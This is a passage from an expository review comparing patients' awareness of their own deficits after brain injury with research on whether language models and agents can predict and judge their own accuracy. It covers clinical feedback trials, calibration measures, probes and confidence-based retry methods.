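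People may become more aware of memory problems before they become less aware of them. Tsouvala and colleagues describe this pattern in a review of 42 studies published between 2016 and July 2026. The heightened awareness occurs in subjective cognitive decline, when a person reports that her memory has got worse but tests do not detect a problem. The pattern was not uniform, and the studies' methods differed too much for the reviewers to say whether a change in awareness could help doctors diagnose the disease early.

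A woman described as having "heightened awareness" reports a decline that does not show up on tests. She may have noticed a real change, because she can compare her memory with what it used to be and the examiner cannot. She may also be anxious and mistaken. A score based on the gap between her complaints and her test results cannot distinguish these two cases. Following her for several years would help, but only 14 of the 42 studies followed people over time.

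If the same people go from complaining about their memory to denying any problem, a failure to update cannot be the whole explanation. A woman who knew at 70 that her memory was getting worse would already have updated her self-image. If updating then stopped, she should still say at 75 that she has a slight memory problem, as Schacter's golfing companion did. To believe that her memory is fine, she would have to lose the belief she had formed. Morris and Mograbi's account allows for this because it includes the loss of self-knowledge as well as the failure to update it.

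### Noticing a failure and forgetting it

The pyramid of Crosson and colleagues does not account for how long awareness lasts, so it gives no fixed place to a patient who realises that she has done badly on a test but says an hour later that her memory is fine. If intellectual awareness has to be a lasting belief, she contradicts the pyramid, as some of the paralysed patients do. If knowing about the deficit for a few minutes is enough, she may reach the top of the pyramid just after the test and be below its base an hour later.

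The distinction between offline and online awareness describes her better. She judges herself well during or just after a task, but her stored beliefs are out of date. Toglia and Kirk's model also includes gradual learning from failures, which does not happen in her case.

Her accurate estimates are also weaker evidence of emergent and anticipatory awareness than they seem. She may have noticed no difficulty while recalling the words, and worked out her score afterwards by counting the ones she remembered saying. To rule this out, an examiner would have to record when she first recognises a difficulty, as Moro and colleagues did with their paralysed patients.

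A patient may also predict her next score accurately just by repeating her last one. In Silva and colleagues' study, patients' predictions for the second attempt correlated more strongly with their scores on the first attempt (0.58) than with their scores on the second (0.46). A patient needs to remember her score for only a minute to repeat it, and can do so without understanding that her memory is poor. An examiner could test for that understanding by changing the task, for example by asking a woman who has just recalled four words whether she would remember to pass on a telephone message that evening.

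A therapist who talks to such a patient right after a test may overestimate what the patient can manage alone. The patient may agree that she needs a diary and then leave it closed all evening because she no longer believes she needs it. She could still use a recognition compensation when she notices a problem as it happens, but someone else will probably have to remind her of anything she has to do later.

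## Prediction and feedback as a treatment

A therapist can turn the prediction test into a treatment by telling the patient how she did and helping her use the result. The patient predicts how a task will go, attempts it, judges her attempt, compares her prediction and judgment with the actual result, and plans the next attempt. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* cites a simple 1995 version by Rebmann and Hannon, in which patients repeatedly predict a test score and then see the real one. Later programmes mostly use everyday tasks such as cooking.

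The treatment follows Toglia and Kirk's idea that people revise their beliefs about themselves when a task goes differently than they expected. Asking patients to predict their performance aloud makes the difference between prediction and result harder to overlook, because a patient who burns the rice without having predicted anything can easily decide afterwards that she had expected to burn it.

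The patient might learn only to stop burning rice. Or she might begin to check her work in tasks she has never practised with a therapist, or come to believe that her memory is worse than it was before her injury. Researchers need a separate test for each of these changes.

### A session in the kitchen

*Comparison of error-based and errorless learning* (Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme in which people with severe traumatic brain injuries learn to make a stir-fry at home. In the first session, the therapist cooks and deliberately makes mistakes, such as leaving out a step. The patient checks the recipe, stops her and explains what she should have done. He then cooks the meal himself.

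Suppose he is now in his second session. He reads through the recipe and says what could go wrong at each step. He expects to forget the rice while he is frying, so he decides to set a timer. He foresees no other trouble. The timer works, but he heats the oil before he chops any vegetables. The therapist waits up to ten seconds to see whether he will notice. When he does not, she asks him to stop and check what he needs to do. He looks at the recipe and takes the pan off the heat. If this general prompt had failed, she would have given a more specific one.

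Afterwards, he says the meal went well apart from the oil. The therapist reminds him that he also forgot the sauce until she prompted him. They discuss what the two mistakes have in common, and he decides to tick off each step next time. At the start of the fourth session, he watches parts of a video of himself cooking in the third. The therapist gives fewer prompts over the weeks.

A therapist learns more from this session than from a prediction of the total number of mistakes. The patient showed anticipatory awareness of the problem with the rice. He needed a prompt to notice the problem with the oil, so he showed no emergent awareness of it, but he could correct the mistake once he looked for it. The discussion afterwards is meant to build intellectual awareness by connecting the mistakes to his memory.

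### Doing better without judging better

In 2007, Goverover's group tested whether patients benefit more from practising tasks if they also predict and review their performance. A committee of the US National Academies describes the trial in its review of treatments for brain injury. The researchers randomly assigned 20 patients with moderate to severe injuries to two groups, which practised the same everyday tasks in six 45-minute sessions over three weeks. One group also predicted their performance, judged it immediately afterwards, received feedback from the therapist and wrote about the experience in a journal.

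The patients who predicted and reviewed their performance improved more at carrying out everyday tasks and at regulating their own work. But they did not improve significantly more in task-specific awareness, the outcome closest to what they had practised. The groups also did not differ on the Awareness Questionnaire, which asks people to compare their current abilities with those they had before the injury.

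Patients may therefore perform better without judging their own abilities more accurately. Predicting what could go wrong with a meal is also a way of planning it, and a patient who plans to use a timer is less likely to burn the rice, even if his general opinion of his memory stays the same. The trial had only 20 patients, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in awareness. Both groups also practised the tasks, and practice alone may have taught the comparison group something about their difficulties.

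In *Video feedback on functional task performance improves self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, Schmidt, Fleming and colleagues (2013) compared three kinds of feedback on preparing a meal. One group watched a video of their performance and discussed it with a therapist, another received only the therapist's comments, and a third had only the experience of doing the task. Video with discussion reduced errors and improved self-awareness more than either of the other conditions. A recording of the meal is harder for a patient to dispute than a therapist's account of it.

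The main measure of online awareness in this trial was the number of errors patients made while preparing the meal, according to the follow-up study *Maintenance of treatment effects*. This measure mixes awareness with skill, because a patient who has learned the recipe by heart will make few errors even if he would not notice them. An examiner could separate the two by recording what share of his errors the patient corrects without a prompt, or by asking him to predict how he would manage an unfamiliar recipe.

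### From a stir-fry to a chocolate cake

Therapists who work with people with severe memory loss often try to prevent mistakes. In errorless learning, the therapist demonstrates each step, the patient copies it, and the therapist steps in before the patient makes a mistake. Patients learn particular skills well this way, such as sending a text message, but tend not to apply them to new tasks. Ownsworth and colleagues argue that patients come to depend on the therapist to catch their mistakes. The stir-fry programme uses the opposite approach, error-based learning.

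Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?*, compared the two approaches in 54 adults with severe injuries, 27 in each group. Both groups had eight weekly 90-minute sessions at home. They made the stir-fry for the first four sessions, then practised activities related to their own goals, such as running errands in a shopping centre.

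About a week after the last session, participants baked a chocolate cake and made an omelette in their own kitchens without help. Raters who did not know which training each participant had received scored the cooking. After adjustment for education and errors made before training, the error-based group averaged 36.3 errors and the errorless group 42.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 11.7 errors, so the benefit could be substantial or very small.

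This is the best evidence among these trials that patients can apply what they learn to a task they have not practised. But the new task was similar to the practised one, since both involved following a recipe in the same kitchen. On a less similar task, planning a route around a zoo on a map, the groups did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit there. The researchers had calculated that they needed 123 participants, more than twice as many as they recruited.

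The error-based group may have benefited from recalling the steps for themselves rather than from making mistakes. The errorless group copied a demonstration instead, and Ownsworth and colleagues point out that recalling information is an effective way to learn it. The trial also cannot show how much predicting contributed, because the same participants received prompts, watched a video and reviewed their work. To isolate the effect of prediction, researchers would have to give two groups the same practice and feedback and ask only one to predict.

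The advantage on new recipes matters when choosing a compensation. Ownsworth and colleagues suggest errorless learning for fixed skills, such as setting an alarm on a phone, and error-based learning for tasks that vary. A patient who follows the same rule every time can manage with a situational compensation, but he needs to notice or foresee problems when the rule no longer fits, for example when a recipe uses the oven instead of the stove.

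### Changing general beliefs

In 2006, Cheng and Man compared an awareness programme with conventional rehabilitation in 21 patients with traumatic brain injuries. According to the National Academies committee, patients in the programme had two individual sessions a day, five days a week, for four weeks. They learned about their deficits, set goals for practical tasks and then evaluated their performance against those goals.

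The researchers measured awareness with the Self-Awareness of Deficits Interview, in which a clinician asks questions such as whether the patient has changed since the accident. The clinician rates how well the patient understands his impairments and their effects, and how realistic his goals are. Patients in the awareness programme improved more on this interview than the comparison group, but they did not become more independent in everyday life.

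These patients had spent a month learning about their deficits, so they may have given better answers without expecting trouble in a particular task. Bivona and colleagues raised the same objection to relying on what patients say. The lack of a practical benefit is consistent with this objection, although four weeks may be too short for better awareness to change how people live.

Conversely, behaviour can improve without a change in measured awareness. The committee describes a 2010 study by Toglia's group in which four patients practised the same strategies on different tasks and in different places, such as a kitchen and an office. They used the strategies more and regulated their work better across tasks, but their general awareness did not change. In 1998, Sohlberg's group treated three people who had been injured 7 to 21 years earlier. Changes in their behaviour, such as acting more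 independently, suggested that they had become more aware, but their own ratings and their caregivers' ratings did not change.

In the 2017 trial, Ownsworth and colleagues did find a difference in general awareness. After the training, participants in the error-based group rated themselves 5.8 points higher than their caregivers rated them on the Awareness Questionnaire, which is scored from 17 to 85. In the errorless group, the gap was 10.1 points. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups only just excluded zero, and the researchers did not adjust for testing ten outcomes.

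The gap between patients' and caregivers' ratings can shrink because caregivers change their opinion, even if patients do not. Caregivers also rated the error-based group as more competent on another questionnaire. If they had also become more positive on the Awareness Questionnaire, that alone would have narrowed the gap. Researchers can check for this by reporting the two sets of ratings separately.

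Six months later, the groups no longer differed, mostly because the errorless group's gap had fallen from 10.1 to 6.3 points. The error-based group's gap had grown only slightly, from 5.8 to 7.2 points, and was still smaller than the 11.5 points before training. That group had therefore kept most of its improvement, whereas many patients with Alzheimer's disease lose what they learned within an hour. Error-based learning may have brought forward an improvement that would have happened anyway. The researchers did not repeat the cooking test at six months, so it is unknown whether the benefit in cooking lasted.

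Ownsworth and colleagues' 2013 paper cites a meta-analysis of three randomised trials in which feedback improved self-awareness by 0.64 standard deviations and performance on practical tasks by 0.90, compared with a waiting list or conventional therapy. These effects are sizeable, but the trials had only 62 participants in total. The National Academies committee found no evidence that the gains in the 2006 and 2007 trials lasted or extended beyond the kinds of task patients had practised.

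Patients with the poorest awareness may benefit least. *Treatment of unawareness of deficits in patients*, a systematic review, found that five of nine high-quality studies reported that awareness improved in people who already knew something about their impairments. It could not recommend any treatment for people whose awareness remains severely impaired long after the injury.

In their 2026 review, Sigala and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether exercises for planning and self-control also improve awareness, so this training is not a reliable substitute for treating awareness directly. They recommend starting with awareness when a patient's executive functions are relatively intact but the patient overlooks problems in a particular area.

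### Showing patients their paralysis

Video has also helped a woman with severe anosognosia for hemiplegia, the denial of paralysis on one side of the body. In 2009, Fotopoulou's group reported that she acknowledged her paralysis as soon as she watched a recording of herself, and did not return to denying it. The condition often fades by itself, but such a sudden change is unlikely to be a coincidence. This is a single case, so it cannot show how often the method works.

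The recording gave her an outside view of her body. Latgé-Tovar and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier for people to judge themselves, and cite two studies in which watching videos of themselves improved patients' awareness of their motor deficits. But she also watched the recording after the attempt, and it may have helped that she was no longer trying to move. In the experiment with the rubber arm, patients misjudged what they saw only when they had intended to move. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing patients a live video of themselves from the outside while they try to lift the arm.

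In 2015, Moro and colleagues tried error-based training with four patients who had anosognosia for hemiplegia. The patients attempted actions they could not perform, analysed their mistakes and discussed why they had failed. Their awareness improved, but the study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

This method should work best for patients who discover their paralysis when they try to move, because they can then discuss the failed attempt. Patients who insist that they moved may need to see a recording of the attempt.

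A patient who recognises one failure may still not foresee the next. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, describe a man who became more aware of his paralysis while researchers passed a weak electric current through his scalp, over the right premotor cortex, which helps to plan movement. His awareness improved only when he attempted an action with his eyes open. When the researchers asked about actions he had not attempted, he was as unaware as before.

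### The distress of seeing one's mistakes

A treatment that shows people what they can no longer do might distress them. Some of Fordyce and Roueche's patients did become more distressed during the programme, although the feedback may not have been the cause.

The 2017 trial by Ownsworth and colleagues is more reassuring, because depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly in the error-based group. All three fell in the errorless group, perhaps because those participants spent eight weeks hearing that they were doing well. But that group had started with a higher average depression score (14.8, against 9.7), which left more room for improvement. The groups did not differ significantly in mood after the training or six months later.

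These results may not apply to the patients who are most at risk, because the researchers excluded people with severe, uncontrolled mood symptoms. Patients in denial are also more likely to become angry when someone tells them about a deficit. Fleming, in *Metacognitive Occupation Based Training in Traumatic Brain Injury*, considers counselling or psychotherapy more suitable for them, and practical tasks with feedback more suitable for people whose unawareness comes from brain damage. A therapist who mistakes denial for unawareness could therefore make a patient more defensive by showing them a video of their mistakes.

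## From 2022: language models asked before and after a single answer

Testing awareness by asking for a prediction requires a task with a score and a participant who can state an expectation. A language model, a program trained to continue text, can state one. Since 2022, researchers have asked models how likely they are to answer a question correctly, had them answer it, and then asked how likely the answer is to be right.

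### Translating the three kinds of awareness

A language model's general statement that it often makes mistakes when multiplying large numbers corresponds to intellectual awareness. A forecast for one particular multiplication corresponds to anticipatory awareness, and stopping partway through because it has detected an error corresponds to emergent awareness. An estimate given after the answer is a postdiction. It is weaker evidence of emergent awareness, because the model may detect the error only when someone asks it to check.

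This translation is an interpretation, since most machine-learning papers write about confidence, calibration or metacognition instead of using the clinical terms. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find that researchers use "metacognition" for anything from revising an answer to reporting on internal states. Here, "noticing" an error refers only to what a model does, not to whether it experiences anything.

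The comparison with patients is limited because a patient with anosognosia has lost an ability, while a model that overpredicts may never have had it. The patient's high prediction may describe the memory she used to have, but an outdated self-image is not an obvious explanation for the model's. The model may instead have learned a confident tone from the human writing it was trained on.

A model may also keep no memory between sessions. It can then lose a corrected estimate of its performance when the conversation ends because its designers gave it no way to store one, whereas patients with Alzheimer's disease often lose theirs within an hour because of their illness. Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers usually remain in the text it is working from, so forgetting is a poor explanation if it misjudges them.

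This lack of memory lets researchers ask a model the same question 30 times without one attempt influencing the next. They can also ask for the forecast in one conversation and the answer in another, so that the model does not adjust its performance to match the forecast.

### A probability before the answer and another after it

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used two measures that became a starting point for later work. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimated probability, before answering, that it knows the answer. P(True) is the probability it gives afterwards that a particular answer is correct.

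To obtain P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. They then showed it the question again with its own answer and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, so they could use the probability of (A) as P(True) without asking the model to state a number.

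With no examples to follow, the model mostly gave probabilities near 50%, whether its answer was right or wrong. After 20 worked examples, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be correct when it rated them above 50% than they were overall. It judged short answers better still when it was shown five of its attempts at once. If the attempts to name the third president include Jefferson, Monroe, Adams and Washington, the disagreement suggests that any one of them may be wrong.

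P(True) differs somewhat from a patient's postdiction, because a patient can remember struggling to recall the words. The model is closer to an examiner marking a script, since it is given an answer and generally has no explicit way to tell whether it or someone else wrote it.

P(IK) required training. For each of many trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers from the model and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the correct forecast was two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict this proportion from the question alone.

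The researchers tested the trained model on new trivia questions and on other kinds of task. The table gives the AUROC for one model trained only on trivia and another trained on the first four tasks. Neither model was trained on the mathematical word problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
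| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone helped the model rank its successes above its failures on every other task, though only slightly on some. Its calibration transferred less well. Its forecasts on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low, whereas patients with anosognosia overestimate how well they will do. On the passages, the model's forecasts were low almost regardless of how it did.

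The forecasts also changed with information in the prompt, so the model had not simply memorised which trivia questions it could answer. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when the researchers placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Correct hints also raised P(IK) on mathematical problems. Misleading hints raised it less, and hints that belonged to a different problem lowered it.

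P(IK) measures how well a model can learn to predict its own performance, which may be better than it predicts without training. In that respect it is more like a patient's prediction after a course of treatment than her first prediction. Researchers read P(IK) from an added output, and a user who asks the model how confident it is may get a quite different answer. An accurate P(IK) also doesn't show that the model is judging its own knowledge and not just the difficulty of the question, which needs a separate test.

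### People and chatbots play the same games

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, used a method closer to the clinical one. They gave people and chatbots the same games and asked for estimates in words and numbers. In three of the five studies, participants predicted their total score, played, and then estimated how many answers they had got right.

In the first of these games, participants tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. The second had 22 trivia questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in a season. The third had 30 questions about life at a university that was left unnamed so that nobody could look up the answers. Everyone first did a few practice items and learned the correct answers to those, but received no feedback during the game.

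The table shows average scores. Each chatbot played the sketch game 30 times and the other games 100 times.

| Game | Participant | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
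| | Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini's result on the sketches looks most like anosognosia. It identified fewer than one sketch out of 20 on average, yet its estimate of its score rose from 10 before the task to more than 14 afterward.

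People and some of the chatbots estimated their scores more accurately after some games than before them, although Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Cash and colleagues measured how far each participant's estimate was from the true score, in either direction. By this measure, people clearly improved on the sketches, from an average error of 2.95 to 2.36, but only marginally on the university questions (p = 0.07) and not at all on the trivia. Haiku improved in both of the games it played, and Sonnet improved on the trivia but got worse on the university questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved.

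An estimate could improve without the participant noticing any errors. Sonnet's average estimate rose by about one question in both games. This made it more accurate on the trivia, where its prediction had been too low, and less accurate on the university questions, where its prediction had been nearly right. Haiku's estimate fell both times, which improved it because both predictions had been too high. People's estimates also fell in all three games. On the trivia they ended up below 11, the score people could expect from guessing.

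A fixed habit of raising or lowering the estimate after a game could produce all of these changes. Haiku's confidence in individual trivia answers supports this explanation, because it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Haiku is therefore unlikely to have corrected its total by counting its wrong answers. The same doubt applies to the people, whose AUROC on the trivia was 0.50. A better test would check whether the estimate falls further after a bad game than after a good one.

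The chatbots' averages are also less certain than they look, because a hundred conversations with Haiku are closer to one participant playing the same game a hundred times than to a hundred separate participants. The researchers collected these data between May 2024 and March 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested. The study is therefore better evidence about how to compare people with models than about what models can do now.

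### Information that the stated forecast leaves out

A model's internal activity while it reads a question may contain more information about whether it will answer correctly than its stated forecast does. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They recorded each model's activity, a long list of numbers, just after it read a question and before it began to answer.

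They then built a probe, a simple formula that predicts success from this activity. They averaged the activity over all the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and separately over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, *w*, and the point halfway between them is *μ*. For a new question with activity *h*, the probe's score is

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

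A higher score means that the activity lies further towards the side of the correct answers. The researchers built the probe from trivia questions and tested it on other kinds. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the study, they obtained these AUROCs:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.694 | 0.880 |
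| Olympic gold medals | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.598 | 0.499 |

The probe beat the stated forecast on all four kinds of factual question, but not on simple arithmetic. On the word problems, which take several steps to solve, it did no better than chance. Probes built from the word problems did better, so the model's activity contained some information about success on them, but in a different form.

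A probe might succeed merely because some topics are harder than others. To check this, the researchers trained another predictor on a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate system. For most of the models, this predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia. But it did much worse on most other kinds of question, so the probe was using information that carried over better than topic difficulty.

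This result recalls the paralysed patients who denied their paralysis but gripped a tray near the middle, as if they knew that the other hand would not help. But those patients used the information themselves when they chose where to grip. With a probe, researchers extract the information using thousands of answers they have already marked, and the model might not use it. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer, mostly on questions with the lowest probe scores, which suggests that they do use it. This is still only a correlation. To show that a model relies on the activity the probe measures, researchers would have to alter that activity and see whether the replies change.

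### The estimate after the answer is somewhat better

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked newer models for a probability of success before each answer and another after it. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models on nine sets of questions about facts, logic and mathematics.

The estimate made after answering was better in nearly all the comparisons, though usually not by much. The largest gain was on mathematics, where the AUROC rose from 0.61 before the answer to 0.77 after it for the two proprietary models, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for the open models. Working through a problem can reveal difficulties not apparent from the question, such as an equation with no sensible solution, so it makes sense that mathematics benefited most.

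Kale also reports calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate among answers given with similar confidence. On mathematics, this fell from 0.29 to 0.21 for the proprietary models. The sizes of these errors may be misleading, because Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. If a model usually gets 90% of such questions right and states 90% confidence, removing enough of its successes to bring the rate down to 65% will make it look overconfident by 25 percentage points. Comparing the two estimates is safer, because both concern the same questions.

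Kale calls the later estimate a "judgement of learning", which could mislead readers who compare it with studies of people. In psychology, a judgement of learning is a prediction made before the test, whereas Kale's is a postdiction. Kale calls the earlier estimate a "feeling of knowing", but it differs from Hart's because it comes before any attempt to answer. Liu and colleagues describe work by Huff and Ulakçı that uses "judgement of learning" in its usual sense. GPT models had to predict their future memory performance, and largely failed.

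The better estimate takes more than twice as much computing, because the model has to produce the whole answer first. Kale therefore tried to obtain it in advance. Kale first trained a probe to predict success from the open models' activity after an answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's estimates from the activity before the answer. Once trained, the second predictor needs only the question.

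| Questions | Ordinary probe before the answer | Predictor trained on the later estimates | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The predictor trained on the later estimates had a higher AUROC than the ordinary probe for all three kinds of question, possibly because those estimates are better training targets than right-or-wrong results. If a model gets a question right by luck, the result is recorded as a success, but the later estimate can still be 60%. The predictor also worked on new sets of questions of the same kind, but much less well when it was trained on factual questions and tested on mathematics.

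Therapists also use what patients learn after a task to improve the patients' next prediction. But Kale's method trained a separate predictor, so it did not change what the models said about themselves. It is more like teaching a therapist to recognise when a patient is about to fail than teaching the patient.

A model may also give a better estimate after answering without having checked whether the answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares the confidence that models state after answering with whether they keep the answer when they can later withdraw it. Stated confidence tracked whether the model kept its answer much more closely than whether the answer was correct. This was also true of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A confident postdiction may therefore mainly indicate that the model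 will keep its answer.

None of these designs tests emergent awareness directly, because they collect an estimate only after the answer is complete. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) raises the related question of whether a model forms its confidence automatically while answering or only when asked. A model could in principle use confidence formed while answering to stop and correct itself. If confidence forms only on request, a good postdiction would show that the model can review its work, but not that it had noticed anything wrong while answering.

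### Using the estimates to decide on another attempt

People can monitor their memory accurately and still fail to act on what they learn. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in language models. In nine models, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, whether the models were asked before or after answering. But they did not consistently reason for longer on problems where they were less confident.

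Cao and colleagues built a program that acts on the estimates for the model. It works in four steps:

1. The model estimates, before starting, how likely it is to solve the problem.
2. It solves the problem, estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and gives a reason for its confidence or doubt.
3. A rule combines the two estimates and either accepts the answer or asks for another attempt. The researchers fit this rule separately for each model, using 100 other problems.
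4. If there have been several attempts, the model compares them in a separate step and chooses one.

A new attempt starts with the earlier answers and the reasons for doubting them, but without the earlier reasoning, so that the model does not repeat the same mistake.

On 1,859 difficult questions in science, programming and the interpretation of images, the program raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It averaged 2.4 attempts and $0.78 per question. Always making four attempts and combining them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42 per question. The estimates were therefore useful for deciding which questions to give more attempts, although part of the gain came from what the program passed on to each new attempt.

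The forecast before the answer may have contributed little to this. For one of the models Cao and colleagues examined, the estimate after the answer had an AUROC of 0.745 alone, and adding the earlier forecast raised it only to 0.757. The later estimate was much better at identifying hard problems than the best of several attempts at the same problem, so the program does not show the model that estimate in the final step.

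In the clinical scheme for choosing compensations, this arrangement falls between recognition and external compensation. The doubt comes from the model, as in the first type, but something outside the model has to act on it, as in the second. Similarly, a patient might admit, when her husband asks, that she isn't sure what day the dentist said, and he then calls the receptionist because she wouldn't have.

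### Has the model already tried the question?

Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely it is to multiply 48 by 37 correctly. The model writes out the multiplication, gets 1,776, checks it, and gives a probability of 98%. This figure comes before the official answer but after an attempt, so the "prediction" is a postdiction. A patient who has to predict her recall of a list cannot make such an attempt first, because she has not yet heard the words.

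The main threat to the validity of forecasts for single questions is that the model may have already tried the question before giving its forecast. An accurate forecast then doesn't show that the model can foresee a difficulty. The estimates before and after the answer will also be nearly the same, so a researcher comparing them might conclude that the model learned nothing from its attempt, when the first estimate already reflected what it had learned.

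If a model visibly attempts a task before forecasting its performance, the researcher can discard the forecast. But many models reason in text that the researcher may not see. In an experiment with 1,140 short programming tasks, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* therefore includes reasoning models only with their reasoning allowance set to zero, since they could otherwise solve a task before giving a forecast. Under these conditions, every model overestimated its success rate. Kale limited the open models to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, when they stated their confidence, leaving little room for reasoning. Cao and colleagues told the model not to calculate or reason before its first estimate, but a model may still do so, sometimes only in text that others can't see.

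Preventing written reasoning may not ensure that a model forecasts before it answers, because it can work out a simple answer while it is still processing the question. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small models to forecast their accuracy on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. The correlation between forecast and accuracy was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the forecasts the models had stated before it.

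The researchers then compared the forecasts with how consistently a model would choose the same option if it answered repeatedly. For a question with M options, they defined

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If a model gives each of four options 25%, its consistency is 0. If it gives one option 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is about 0.88, whether or not the favoured option is correct.

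On questions similar to those used in training, the forecasts tracked accuracy. On less familiar topics, they tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. One model, trained and tested on different areas of medicine, produced forecasts that correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high forecasts for many questions that it reliably got wrong. When it put 97% on a wrong option, its chance of success was at most 3%, but its forecast was similar to those it gave when it put a high probability on the correct option.

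A forecast that tracks how consistently a model answers looks like a report on an attempt the model has already partly made. Yax and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the model may instead recognise the sort of question on which its answers vary, without having settled on an answer. The same uncertainty applies to the probes in *No Answer Needed*. They could predict success at simple sums, which a model may be able to do while reading the question. Probes trained on trivia failed to predict success on word problems, which usually take written steps.

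People make silent attempts too. Someone asked whether she will know the capital of Australia will probably try to recall it before she replies. Hart avoided this problem in 1965 by asking only about questions that people had already failed to answer, and researchers could use the same method with models.

Researchers can also prevent a silent attempt by withholding the questions. In the games that Cash and colleagues used, people and chatbots predicted their total scores before they saw any of the scored items. But participants who have not seen the questions cannot say which ones they will get wrong. Their predictions may reflect only a general opinion of their ability at such games, which is closer to intellectual than to anticipatory awareness. To get a forecast for a particular task without a silent attempt, researchers can instead show the model a task that is too long to finish in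 advance, such as repairing a fault in a large program.

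## 2025 and 2026: agents asked before, during and after a long task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. It might run a command, read the result and choose the next command dozens of times before it submits anything. It cannot silently finish such a task before forecasting how well it will do, because it needs the tools' output. Researchers can also ask for another forecast during the task, to look for something closer to emergent awareness. Between December 2025 and August 2026, three groups did this and reached results that seem to conflict.

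### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut published *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* in December 2025. In their first experiment, on 1,140 short programming tasks, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families all overestimated their success rates, although they were told that failing after a confident forecast would be a serious mistake. But most of the models were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Stronger Claude models overestimated steadily less and appeared to rank the tasks better, though most Claude models still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend.

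In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one Python task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it did not. The model then learned the result and its total profit, and the whole history stayed in the conversation for the next offer.

Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. They used every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts, 2⁹ = 512 in all, so half of the tasks offered were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

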